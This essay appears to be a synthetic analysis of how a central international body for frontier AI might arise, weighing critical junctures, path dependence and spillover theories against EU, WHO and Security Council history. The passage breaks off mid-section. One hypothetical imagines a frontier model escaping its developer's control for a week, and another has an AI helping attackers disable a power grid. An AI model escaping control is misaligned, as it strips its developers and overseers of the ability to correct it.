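# Critical junctures, path dependence and spillover: how a central AI governance body could come about

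## The question, and the European history behind the theories

A central AI body would be an international organization with authority over frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments have founded organizations with comparable authority over nuclear materials, civil aviation and trade. For AI, they have mostly set up forums, expert panels and networks. Political scientists disagree about how states come to create stronger international institutions. Some hold that these institutions emerge in short periods of upheaval and change little afterwards, while others hold that they grow out of weaker ones. Much of the argument concerns the history of the European Union, which began with a 1951 treaty on coal and steel and now has a court, a parliament and a currency.

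### What a central AI body would do

In September 2026, twenty-two leaders from Norway, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and elsewhere issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the Finnish president's website. They wrote that such a body would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

Setting standards means agreeing on what developers should do, such as which dangerous abilities to test for before release or how well to guard a model against theft. Standards can be binding, recommended or somewhere in between. For example, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization must either apply its safety standards or formally report any departures from them.

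Verification means checking that governments and companies do what they have promised. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites, but a body could "enable verification", in the leaders' phrase, without employing any inspectors. It could accredit private evaluators or secure access to models for national testing institutes.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold, the body would call governments together. The leaders did not specify who would decide that a model had reached one, or what governments could then order. They asked UN member states only to "explore creating" the body.

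The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Three come close to the leaders' list: coordinating policy and regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, and responding to emergencies. The other four are building scientific consensus, building political consensus, conducting joint research, and sharing AI's benefits. An organization that did only those last four things could be useful, but it would have no authority over frontier AI and so would not be a central AI body.

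Some people who want stronger control of AI oppose a central body. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, instead proposes a network of national and regional testing institutes, with internet security as the precedent. After the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, incident-response teams multiplied in different countries and sectors, and from 1990 they coordinated through a forum called FIRST, with no global authority above them. Such a network bears on whether a central body would be a good idea and, separately, on how one could come about. If it worked well, it might remove the demand for a central body, or it might turn into one.

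No body with the three functions and power over the leading developers exists. The nearest candidates each lack something essential:

- The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel to assess evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).
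- The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai, does have a founding treaty, which 29 states signed on 16 July 2026. Its functions, as Magliveras (2026) sets them out, include aligning technical standards but not verifying what developers do. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not among the 37 members that appear in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.
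- Nine governments and nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The text, which is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), leaves oversight with national authorities. On reporting serious incidents, the signatories saw value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, including for foreign companies that put their models on the European market. But it is the law of one region, and neither the United States nor China has a vote on it.

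### How an international organization works

States use the term "international organization" loosely. *International AI Institutions* includes informal groups such as the G7, as well as small offices that support a single treaty. A body with authority over frontier AI would almost certainly need to be a more formal organization founded by treaty, like the World Health Organization.

A founding treaty is a contract among states that sets out an organization's purposes, organs and rules. A state signals its intent by signing the treaty and becomes bound when it ratifies it, which means confirming it under its own domestic procedure. In the United States, this requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty enters into force once a stated number of countries have ratified it. WAICO's founders set that number at three, which Magliveras calls the minimum possible. Such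 a low threshold allows the organization to start early, but with the risk that it will have hardly any members.

Member states meet in an assembly or council to make decisions. A secretariat, made up of the permanent staff and their head, prepares those decisions and carries them out. WAICO has only a Council and a Secretariat, though the Council may create subsidiary bodies. Larger organizations often also have an executive board of selected members, and a few have a court.

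How much the organization can do depends on how much authority states delegate to it. They may limit its staff to collecting reports, or let them draft rules or inspect sites. The European Commission, which grew out of the secretariats of the early European bodies, proposes nearly all EU laws and can fine companies. Governments delegate because some tasks are hard to do alone, such as checking on a rival in a way that third countries will believe. They keep some control over the staff through appointments, votes and money. WAICO's members will pay on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and its Council may also accept contributions from corporations and individuals.

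Voting rules determine whose objections can block a decision. Under unanimity, every member has a veto. Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects, so in practice any state willing to object has much the same power. Majority voting removes the veto.

WAICO's Council must first seek consensus. If every effort fails, it decides by two thirds of the members present and voting, with two thirds of all members needed for a quorum. With 29 members, 20 make a quorum, and if all 20 vote, 14 could bind the organization, which is fewer than half its members. (Magliveras gives 13, which falls just short of two thirds.) With only the three members needed to start, two would make a quorum and could run the organization.

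Majority voting has a limit when a few countries hold most of what the rules cover. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over the objections of the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Abstentions do not count as votes in the General Assembly's committees, so 79 states out of 183 were enough. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so a government that loses the vote can ignore the result. But the United States would probably stay out of an organization that could verify what American companies do if other members could outvote it on how to do the verification.

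Amending a founding treaty is usually harder than making any decision under it. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A change to the EU's treaties needs ratification by every member state. Founders therefore decide a good deal for their successors, but they can leave some flexibility, for instance by letting a council add technical annexes or create new committees without a new treaty. *International AI Institutions* lists the rules for updating a mandate among the open questions for an AI body. This question is difficult because a threshold written for one year's models may mean little two years later.

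Members can also leave. WAICO's agreement requires a year's notice, and a departing state still owes its unpaid contributions.

### European integration, 1951 to 2020

States have delegated more to the European Union than to any other international organization, and theorists have followed every step of it. Integration, in this literature, means roughly the movement of decisions from separate national governments to common institutions. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, trace one of the main theories of the process to the work of Ernst Haas and Leon Lindberg in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the first European communities were only a few years old. The main dates are these:

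- 1951: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty founding the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority.
- 1957: The same six countries signed the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, built around a customs union. A companion treaty created Euratom, for nuclear energy. Both took effect in January 1958.
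- 1965–66: In the "empty chair" crisis, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, kept French ministers away from Community meetings and effectively paralysed the Community.
- 1986: Twelve members signed the Single European Act, in force from July 1987, which set the end of 1992 as the deadline for a single market and extended majority voting among ministers.
- 1992: The twelve signed the Maastricht Treaty, in force from November 1993, which founded the European Union and laid down the path to a single currency. The euro followed in 1999.
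- 2010 onwards: In the euro crisis, several countries that used the currency needed rescue loans. Euro governments opened a permanent rescue fund in 2012, and the European Central Bank took over supervision of the largest banks in 2014.
- 2020: In July the leaders of the 27 members agreed on a recovery fund of €750 billion, which the Commission was to raise by borrowing on behalf of the Union.

This list fits more than one pattern. Six governments began by pooling two industries and eventually borrowed jointly with 21 others, which looks like steady growth. But nearly thirty years passed between the Treaty of Rome and the Single European Act, and the last two steps on the list were both taken in an emergency.

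### Four accounts, and how to tell them apart

The founding-moment view belongs to historical institutionalism, the school that explains institutions by the order and timing of past choices. Its central idea is the critical juncture, a short period in which the usual constraints loosen, so choices have unusually large and lasting effects. Path dependence follows, meaning that early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely and reversal harder.

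The spillover view is neofunctionalism, the theory of Haas and Lindberg. It holds that integration in one area creates pressures and interests that lead to integration in others. For example, governments that agreed on common safety tests for AI might find the results worthless without common rules on access to the models, and the officials and companies involved would start to ask for those rules.

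On the gradual-change view, institutions can be transformed without a founding moment and without attracting much attention. Members can add new rules or tasks to existing ones (layering) or turn an existing body to new purposes (conversion). A rule can also stay the same while its effect changes because circumstances have changed (drift).

According to the state-interest view, or intergovernmentalism, integration follows the interests and bargaining power of national governments, and it goes as far as the most powerful governments want. Crises and secretariats matter mainly through their effect on what those governments want.

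Applied to a central AI body, the four accounts lead to different expectations on four points.

| Account | When the body appears | What triggers it | Who drives it | What form it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding-moment | Soon after a shock, following years of little movement | An event that weakens the usual objections | Leaders in office at the time, and people with a plan ready | A new organization whose first design lasts |
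| Spillover | After a period of narrower cooperation, in steps | Problems that the narrower cooperation cannot solve | Secretariats, companies, officials who work together | An existing body or network with a widening mandate |
| Gradual-change | At no clear date | Many small revisions, or old rules meeting new conditions | States and officials working inside existing bodies | An old body in a new role, with much of its original rulebook |
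| State-interest | When the leading AI powers expect to gain from it | A change in their interests or bargaining power | National governments, above all the United States and China | As much authority as those governments will accept |

One account predicts better than another if it gets more of these points right in advance. The date alone will rarely show which account is better. If an AI system caused a disaster and governments founded a body within the year, that would fit both the founding-moment view and the state-interest view, since a disaster can change what governments want. The form of the body would be better evidence. If its powers matched what Washington and Beijing had been willing to accept beforehand, the disaster would explain little beyond the timing. The founding-moment view would gain support if the powers came from a plan that neither government had supported six months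 earlier, and that lasted after the alarm had faded.

Spillover and gradual change are harder to separate, because both can end with an old organization doing new work. They differ in where the pressure for change comes from. To establish spillover, neofunctionalists need to show that earlier cooperation produced the demand for more, through problems it could not solve or through groups that had come to depend on it. If a few states found a dormant clause and used it, that is conversion, which can happen without spillover.

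Almost any year in AI contains something that a historian could later call a crisis, so a theory predicts nothing if we identify the crisis only after a central governance body appears. A fair test has to count the shocks that produced no institution and the narrow arrangements that never widened. AI's record is too short for that test, so most of the evidence has to come from older cases, primarily Europe.

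## The founding-moment view: critical junctures and path dependence

Many of the world's main international organizations date from a few years in the 1940s. Governments agreed on the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in 1944, on the United Nations in 1945 and on the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1946. All of them still exist eighty years later, and the five countries that took a veto in the UN Security Council in 1945 still have it.

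On the founding-moment view, strong institutions usually come out of crises. In ordinary times, a proposal for one has to get past ministries that would lose powers, companies that would face new rules, legislatures that would have to ratify a treaty, and rival governments that suspect each other's motives. Overcoming one of these obstacles is not enough, but a war or a disaster can weaken them all at once for a while. Whatever leaders agree on in that period then acquires a budget, staff and members who benefit from it, and the staff and members resist later attempts to undo it.

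The founding-moment view claims both that upheavals create opportunities to found new institutions and that institutions, once founded, tend to persist. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an institution can last without having started in an upheaval, and an upheaval can produce an institution that fails within a generation, as the First World War did with the League of Nations.

### What makes a juncture critical

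In *Critical Junctures*, Capoccia traces the concept of a critical juncture to Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan's 1967 study of European party systems. Many later scholars used the term loosely, as another word for a crisis or turning point. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen narrowed it to mean a relatively short period with "a substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest".

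This definition relies on the idea of structure, meaning the economic, cultural, ideological and organizational conditions that normally limit what politicians can do. When these conditions loosen, leaders have more plausible options, and the outcome becomes contingent, meaning that it depends on decisions that could realistically have gone another way. A contingent outcome is not random, and Capoccia stresses that earlier conditions still rule out most of what one could imagine.

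Capoccia and Kelemen offer January 1933 in Germany as a model case. They draw on the historian Henry Turner, who reconstructed the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor. Turner argued that a return to full democracy was no longer possible by then, but a military government was a real alternative. The decision lay with about a dozen men, and Turner concluded from the documents that they were free to decide as they liked. The regime they allowed to take power lasted twelve years.

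A juncture is critical for a particular institution, and the same events may leave others unchanged. If an AI system helped attackers shut down a power grid, Congress might start licensing AI developers while international arrangements stayed as they were. That would be a critical juncture for American regulation but not for a central AI body.

The shock is also distinct from the juncture. *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* (Collier and Munck 2017) illustrates this with Sidney Tarrow's work on the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the attacks were the shock and the remaking of American law that followed was the juncture. Even a severe shock may not produce a juncture. The Great Depression, for example, did not directly contribute to the changes in labour politics that Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier traced in eight Latin American countries.

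Suppose public alarm about AI rose a little every year until no government could refuse a treaty. Capoccia and Kelemen would call that a tipping point rather than a critical juncture, because at no time would a few people's choices have mattered much more than usual. The founding-moment view would not explain a central AI body that came about this way, even if the final signing looked sudden.

More surprisingly, they do not require a critical juncture to produce any change. Leaders may seriously consider a new institution, come close to creating it and then go back to the old arrangement. Such a near miss is still a critical juncture, because the outcome was open.

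*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) adds a distinction between permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, and productive conditions, which then determine the outcome within that looser setting. This distinction explains how an opening can come to nothing. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* frames a similar distinction in terms of necessity and sufficiency. An event's permissive role is to make an outcome possible, and its productive role is to bring it about.

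If a frontier model escaped its developer's control for a week and the scare removed the US Senate's objections, that would be a permissive condition. If no government had a proposal, or if Washington and Beijing put forward incompatible ones, the senators' objections would return before anyone signed anything. A leader willing to spend political capital on a treaty could be a productive condition, and so could an already drafted plan. The scare alone would explain why a body was possible that year, but not why governments created one or what powers they gave it.

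### Comparing junctures

Historians often disagree about which of several moments was the decisive one. Capoccia and Kelemen suggest two measures for comparing them. The probability jump is the increase in the likelihood of the outcome, counted from its lowest point just before or during the juncture. It counts for more if the outcome ends up close to certain. Temporal leverage is the duration of the juncture's impact divided by the duration of the juncture itself. Their formula combines the two:

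criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ (1 − ln P₁) × ln (T₁ ÷ T₀)

P₀ is the probability, at the low point, of the outcome the historian wants to explain, and P₁ is its probability after the juncture. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

In an invented case, an AI accident opens a six-month period in which governments create an inspection body, and fifty years later its rules still govern how inspectors get access to models. The temporal leverage is 50 ÷ 0.5, or 100. If the chance of such an inspection regime existing fifty years on was 10 per cent at its lowest and 60 per cent once the governments had signed, the probability jump is 0.5, and the whole formula gives about 1.5.

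If the same jump had taken five years of negotiation, the leverage would fall from 100 to 10, but the logarithm means the score would fall only by half, to about 0.8. Capoccia and Kelemen included the logarithm so that events would not score as highly critical merely because they were old. A six-month decision that raised the chance from 90 to 95 per cent would score only about 0.2, even with a leverage of 100. An opening that lasted as long as its effects would score zero.

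They offer the formula to make explicit what historians already weigh in their arguments, not to calculate such scores for real cases, since nobody knows the probabilities. The formula also shows why the theory is hard to apply to the present, since T₁ remains unknown for decades.

Their own application, to the European Court of Justice, compares two moments in the growth of European law. Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome allowed national courts to refer questions of European law to the Court, and obliged courts of final appeal to do so. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that accepted it did not foresee its effects. As cases arrived, each ruling gave the Court more precedent for the next, national judges gained the Court's support in domestic disputes, and litigants found a way to challenge national policies.

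The second moment came in 1963 and 1964, when the Court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. Capoccia and Kelemen rate these rulings, which lawyers regard as landmarks, as much less critical than Article 177. The doctrines took until 1979 to gain acceptance across the Community. The Court also had a constant interest in establishing them and a steady supply of cases, so it could well have done so later if it had missed the chance in 1963.

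This is good evidence that a small choice at a founding can have large effects, but weaker evidence that institutions need an upheaval, because Article 177 came out of a treaty negotiation between six governments at peace.

### How early choices become hard to reverse

The idea of path dependence came to political science from economics. Brian Arthur, one of the economists who developed it, used the example of an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. As more drivers choose one side, that side becomes safer for the others. A few chance events, such as a dog running into the road, can put one side ahead, and eventually everyone drives on it. The outcome can't be predicted at the start, and after a few years it is very hard to change.

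Arthur calls this increasing returns, because each step in one direction raises the reward for taking another. Two articles from 2000, one by the political scientist Paul Pierson and one by the sociologist James Mahoney, did much to establish the idea in the study of politics. Mahoney focuses on the rejected alternatives, which become increasingly hard to return to.

Coordination is the simplest source of increasing returns, and it applies directly to states choosing between international forums. Suppose a state values a forum at one point for every other member, and likes forum B's rules five points more than forum A's. The state is indifferent if A leads by five members, but joins A if it leads by six, even though the state prefers B's rules.

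Now suppose A starts with six members and B with none, and thirty more states arrive one at a time, all preferring B by five points. The first joins A, since six is more than five. That raises A's lead to seven, and the other 29 follow. Each of the thirty now gets 35 points, one for each fellow member. If all 36 states were in B, each of the thirty would get 40. But a state that moved to B alone would get only five, and even if all thirty moved together, they would get 34 each, one less than in A. To gain by moving, they would need at least two of the original six to come with them.

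Real forums differ from this one in ways that weaken the lock-in. Unlike a driver, who must pick one side of the road, a state can belong to several forums. It has to choose mainly where duplication is costly or impossible, for example if a developer will open its models to only one team of inspectors. Members also differ in how much they add to a forum's appeal. WAICO has a head start with its 37 members, but it lacks the United States. If an ordinary member adds one point and the United States adds forty, a newcomer would find a rival forum with only the United States in it more attractive than WAICO.

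Sunk costs, a term the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe applied to institutions in 1968, are a second source of persistence. Suppose an inspectorate cost $500 million to set up and costs $100 million a year to run. A better design would also cost $500 million to set up, but only $80 million a year to run. Founders starting from nothing would choose the cheaper design. Once the first inspectorate exists, however, switching would take 25 years to pay for itself, and few finance ministers would back it.

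In both examples the members would leave if leaving were easy enough. Entrenched power is different, because the people who benefit from an arrangement can use its rules to stop others from changing it, even if it serves most members badly. Political scientists put more weight on this than economists do. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that drivers' own choices had little to do with which side of the road most of continental Europe uses. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried the French practice to much of the continent.

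### Lock-in at the Security Council and the World Health Organization

The Security Council veto is the best-known case of entrenched power. All five permanent members must ratify any Charter amendment, so none of them can lose its veto without its own consent. *The path-dependent design of international organizations* (Hanrieder, 2015) uses Pierson's term for such a rule, "self-referencing". Member states have changed the Council where the veto was not at stake. In 1965 they enlarged it from eleven seats to fifteen by adding four temporary seats without a veto.

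The five permanent members may keep their privilege simply because they are still powerful. In Stinchcombe's terms, this would be a constant cause, one that produces the same result every year. Collier and Munck treat constant causes as a rival explanation to path dependence. This explanation may well be the better one for the United States and China. It works less well for Britain and France, which have kept their vetoes despite losing their empires, while Germany, Japan and India have larger economies than France but no veto.

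The WHO provides stronger evidence, because people kept trying to change its structure. Its six regional offices behave almost like separate organizations. Each region's member states choose its director, and the offices largely control their own budgets and staff. No other UN organization gives its regions so much autonomy. Since the early 1990s, outside evaluators have blamed this arrangement for waste and poor coordination.

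Hanrieder traces this structure to a Pan American health bureau that had existed since 1902. When governments met in 1946 to adopt the WHO's constitution, the bureau's members sent 20 of the 51 delegations and blocked a plan to absorb it into the WHO. They compromised by agreeing that the bureau would join "in due course", by mutual consent. The constitution then took nearly two years to collect the 26 ratifications it needed, instead of the few months its drafters had expected. The bureau advised its members to hold back their ratifications and used the time to raise money so that it would become too big to absorb. It became the WHO's American office while remaining an independent organization.

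Under the constitution, the central Executive Board was to appoint the directors of the other regions in agreement with the regional committee. But the new offices copied the American example, chose their own directors, and left the Board to confirm them. They also began to prepare the regional budgets, so states in need of help turned to these offices first and had a reason to defend them.

New Zealand in 1956, Australia in 1958 and Ireland in 1964 proposed more central control over how regional directors were appointed, without success. Halfdan Mahler, director-general from 1973 to 1988, made the regions even stronger. He needed their cooperation for a plan to improve basic health care in poor countries, so he gave them free use of their budget shares and nearly full control over their staff. They accepted the powers but did little for the plan. By 1987 Mahler was complaining in public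 that many treated decentralization as "a blank cheque for pocket money". The United States, the largest contributor, backed a proposal to let the director-general nominate the regional directors, but the Executive Board could not agree on it.

Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, tried again from 1998 with a reform called "One WHO". It included a single budget and more control for headquarters over appointments in member countries. The regional offices hardly took part in the joint budgeting, and Brundtland left after one term. In 2010 a later director-general, Margaret Chan, gave the regional directors the power to appoint even the most senior professional staff.

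These failed attempts make the case persuasive. Without them, one could suppose the regional structure survived because nobody objected to it. American power does not explain the structure either, since in 1946 the United States was lukewarm about a strong Pan American office and wanted the other regional offices to be subordinate.

The WHO, however, fits the claim about openings poorly. Hanrieder expressly distances her account from the idea that institutions change only in major shocks. The regions gained power in steps over sixty years, mostly when a director-general needed something from them. The founders of 1946 were also constrained by an existing organization that dated from 1902.

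Hanrieder also notes that no coalition of major powers had ever threatened to leave the WHO to force a reform of its regions. The United States has since quit, citing excessive interference in national health policy, according to Jetschke and Standaert's *When international organisations grow, power spreads*. That complaint had little to do with the regional offices, so whether they could withstand such a threat remains untested. But a locked-in rule binds only the states that stay, and an organization can keep its rules while losing influence in its field. Gatti (2024), in *Contesting focality in global health governance*, argues that even well-established lead organizations now face challengers, and examines the WHO's relationship with the World Bank as an example.

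### Hindsight, selection and prior causes

Critics of the founding-moment view often begin by objecting that critical junctures can be identified only in hindsight. Collier and Munck make a lasting legacy part of the definition, so nobody can be sure that a critical juncture has occurred until much later. It is unclear how long the legacy must last, and the scholars in their 2017 symposium could not agree on whether Latin America's market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s had lasted long enough to qualify. By that standard, we might have to wait until the 2050s to say whether an AI body founded in 2027 had come out of a critical juncture.

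Capoccia and Kelemen's definition partly solves this problem because it depends on how open the situation was at the time. Contemporaries can observe some of this openness, such as whether governments are discussing options they refused a year ago and whether the legislators who normally block treaties have stopped objecting. Gaskell's *Spotting Social Change In Real Time* describes a proposal by researchers at Berkeley's business school to study such moments as they happen, using surveys and experiments. These studies might detect an opening, but a prediction about whether the results will last has to be based on the mechanisms of path dependence.

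Selection, the habit of studying only the shocks that produced an institution, is a more serious problem. Suppose that all ten of the strongest organizations followed a major shock, but that ninety out of a hundred shocks of similar size produced nothing. A shock would then bring only a one-in-ten chance of an institution, and other factors would have to explain most of the outcome.

The remedy is to study near misses alongside successes. Capoccia did this in earlier work on interwar Europe, comparing democracies that collapsed with others that survived similar crises. For a single case with no obvious comparison, Capoccia and Kelemen recommend counterfactual analysis, or working out what would have followed from a different decision. They limit it with a "minimal-rewrite rule", which allows only alternatives that leaders had, considered and narrowly rejected, and excludes supposed effects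 so far ahead that everything else would have changed too.

These rules make the exercise more disciplined than speculation, but they depend on good records. Governments often keep their negotiating records closed for decades. Even when the archives are open, two historians can read the same minutes and disagree on whether a proposal came close to being adopted.

The deepest disagreement is over how much conditions before the juncture shape the outcome. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, whose work Capoccia discusses, argue that "critical antecedents", differences between countries that existed before a common shock, combine with leaders' choices to produce the outcome. Other scholars go further and attribute the outcome mostly to the antecedents, which would mean it was largely settled before the crisis.

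Capoccia replies that favourable conditions often fail to produce an institution. In Britain, people demanded parliamentary reform from the mid-eighteenth century, but the Reform Act came only in 1832. The historical sociologist Thomas Ertman attributes the Act to a series of political decisions between 1827 and 1835, in which the personal choices of Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington were central. Elsewhere, reformers have tried under good conditions and narrowly failed. Bargaining can also produce a result no participant wanted.

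This shows that conditions are not always enough, but not how much choice mattered in any given case. In the WHO's founding, an antecedent explains much of the outcome. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, advises scholars to leave the matter open until they have examined the evidence. Collier and Munck (2022), in *Tradition and Innovation in Critical Juncture Research*, likewise report that many in the field treat contingency as a matter of degree, to be settled case by case. That seems right, though it makes the theory less bold. A founding moment with little contingency would be hard to tell apart from a bargain that the most powerful states were ready to make.

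The claim about persistence also has a weakness, which the sociologist Stanley Lieberson pointed out. Even with a high chance of survival at each step, the chance of surviving many steps can be low. If a founding rule has a 97 per cent chance of surviving each year unchanged, its chance of lasting fifty years is about 22 per cent. Increasing returns would improve those odds, because the rule should become safer as it ages. If the annual risk started at 3 per cent and halved every decade, the chance of lasting fifty years would be about 56 per cent. The view therefore holds only if the risk falls over time, which a long record of failed reforms, like the WHO's, can help show.

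### What the view predicts for a central AI body

The founding-moment view predicts only forums, panels and declarations until a shock loosens the constraints on the leading AI powers. On this view, more governments signing the September 2026 call by twenty-two leaders would not be enough to create a body with authority over frontier AI. After a sufficient shock, governments would act within months, but most shocks will not be sufficient. Some will change only national law, and others will lead to a serious proposal that narrowly fails, after which the old objections will return.

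During an opening, a small number of people, above all in Washington and Beijing, would probably make the decision. The same accident could therefore lead to a strong inspectorate under one pair of leaders and to a telephone hotline under another. This limits forecasting, because someone who believes the design depends on choices still to come cannot say what it will be.

The founders would also have to deal with existing organizations. WAICO, the UN's scientific panel and the national testing institutes have staff and supporters, and they could bargain for protected places in a new body, much as the Pan American bureau did in 1946. The longer ratification of the founding treaty took, the more time they would have to strengthen their position.

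Once the body existed, the rules most likely to last would be those that help block changes to themselves, such as vetoes, the procedure for choosing the head and the conditions for amending the treaty. If the United States and China each obtained a veto over inspections, they would probably still hold it decades later, even if the leading developers had moved to other countries. Technical standards would probably be easier to revise, unless the founders wrote them into the treaty.

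Two developments would count against the view. During a quiet decade, states might gradually give an existing body the power to verify developers' claims. Or the members of a new body might rewrite its voting rules within ten years of its founding, against the wishes of the states that the original rules favoured.

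## The spillover view: neofunctionalism

Neofunctionalists expect strong institutions to grow out of weaker ones, as governments discover that a common body cannot do its first, limited task well unless they also cooperate on something else. This can happen without a war or disaster, and even if the governments did not want a strong institution when they started.

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, developed neofunctionalism in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the first years of the Coal and Steel Community. Leon Lindberg applied it to the European Economic Community in a 1963 book. Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries are "persuaded to shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". The process would end in a new political community above the existing states. Niemann and Schmitter note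 that Lindberg's definition was more cautious, since it left out loyalties and named no end point.

Spillover is the mechanism behind the process. In Lindberg's definition, which Pan (2015) quotes in *Crises and opportunities*, the first task and grant of power create situations that "can be dealt with only by further expanding the task" and the power. Haas at first thought this was more or less automatic, and predicted that a political community would form in Europe before the end of the Treaty of Rome's planned twelve-year transitional period.

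Andrew Moravcsik (2005), a leading critic, argues in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* that Haas's decisive claim was that the main pressure for further integration comes from earlier integration. Governments might also integrate further because trade is growing anyway, or because a foreign rival alarms them. On this reading, an AI treaty that followed ten years of joint safety testing would not be a case of spillover if the same governments would have signed it without the testing.

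### What Haas and Lindberg assumed

Haas started from the functionalism of David Mitrany, who thought that experts could take over practical tasks across borders, one at a time. He expected people to gradually transfer their loyalty to the organizations that served them well. Mitrany applied this idea to the whole world, and wanted to keep politics out by choosing tasks on which nearly everyone agreed.

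Hooghe and Marks (2005) argue in *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right* that the two theories differ in how they treat politics. Haas and Lindberg thought a shared problem had no effect until people noticed it, lobbied over it and struck a deal. They also expected the staff of common institutions to have their own influence, and they focused on elites rather than popular support.

These elites act mainly out of self-interest. A steel producer, a trade union or a party leader backs a common institution in the hope of gaining something, with enthusiasm for European unity playing little part. But their view of their interests can change as they learn what the institution can do for them. They can also form alliances across borders, so a government does not act as a single unit and is not the only actor that matters. The institution's staff want more powers. Governments, deciding under deadlines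 and with poor information, often fail to foresee the consequences of a compromise.

Haas and Lindberg also relied on two conditions that later changed. They thought the public would tolerate integration without taking much interest in it, an attitude that Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold later called a "permissive consensus". And they seem to have assumed that Europe's economies would keep growing.

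### Functional, political and cultivated spillover

Haas used "spillover" for several processes. Joseph Nye wrote of "cultivated spillover" in 1971, and Pan credits Jeppe Tranholm-Mikkelsen with dividing the concept in 1991 into functional, political and cultivated spillover.

Functional spillover begins when governments cannot reach a goal by the means they have agreed on. Arne Niemann's procedure for identifying spillover, which Pan sets out, requires an original goal, a second issue that affects that goal, and a need to act on the second issue to reach the goal. The pressure to act on the second issue is strong if the goal matters greatly and governments have no other way to reach it.

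The EU's plan to let people cross its internal borders freely is a good example of spillover. A country that stopped checking arrivals from its neighbours would depend on their checks at the EU's outer border, so it had reason to want common visa rules. It also had reason to want common asylum rules, because someone refused asylum in one country could travel to the next and apply again. Niemann and Schmitter consider this pressure strong, partly because national officials accepted the reasoning.

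Functional spillover can stop when governments find a substitute for wider integration, or when they would rather keep an arrangement that works badly than widen it. It can also stop partway, as in EU immigration policy. Moravcsik found in 2005 that cooperation there still consisted largely of soft norms, shared data and administrative coordination, while governments continued to decide individual cases.

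Political spillover begins with an institution whose decisions matter to organized groups. If a common authority influences steel prices, steelmakers will send lobbyists to it and work with their foreign counterparts. If the lobbying succeeds, they may ask their governments to extend the authority's powers. Haas concentrated on private groups such as these. Lindberg paid more attention to the thousands of national officials who met in the Community's committees, and expected them to get used to seeking joint solutions.

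Spillover stops if the groups do not organize across borders, or if they can get what they want more easily from their own governments. Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas and the theory's main reviser, admits in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter 2002) that cross-border organization proved harder and more uneven than neofunctionalists had expected.

In cultivated spillover, the institution's staff look for bargains that governments have missed. Suppose one government would gain five points from shared reports on AI accidents but lose three from joint inspections, while another would lose three from the reports and gain five from the inspections. Under unanimity, each proposal would fail on its own. If a secretariat combines them, both governments gain two points and the institution gets two new tasks. Haas called this "upgrading common interests".

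This requires the staff to know or notice something the governments do not. Moravcsik doubts the staff often do, since governments have their own experts and good reason to negotiate carefully. A government may also see what the staff are attempting and refuse the whole package.

### From coal and steel to the Treaty of Rome

Haas drew the theory from the Coal and Steel Community, so it should be one of the theory's best cases. On his account, the common market in coal and steel would win supporters by its success and create problems in neighbouring sectors. Firms, unions and parties would then press for more integration, with help from the High Authority, the Community's executive. Haas regarded Euratom and the European Economic Community of 1957 as the result.

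The problems with this view start with its own success story, the European Coal and Steel Community. In *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, Alter and Steinberg (2007) traced the Community's fifty years and found that members regularly ignored its rules. The tariffs and quotas they abolished when the common market opened in 1953 were not protecting anyone. France went on giving its steelmakers cheap loans and controlling prices, while West Germany used tax credits.

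Firms were supposed to publish their prices and keep to them. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not, and allowed them to deviate by up to 2.5 per cent either way. French and Italian opponents challenged the allowance, and the Court of Justice struck it down. Meanwhile, the original problem of securing French access to German coking coal was disappearing as American coal became cheap and plentiful.

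There is better evidence that coal and steel created problems in other sectors. The treaty required railways to charge the same freight rates regardless of a steel firm's nationality, but discriminatory rates persisted and sheltered local producers. This created pressure for a common transport policy, which would have helped the common market to work, but governments refused to create a transport community.

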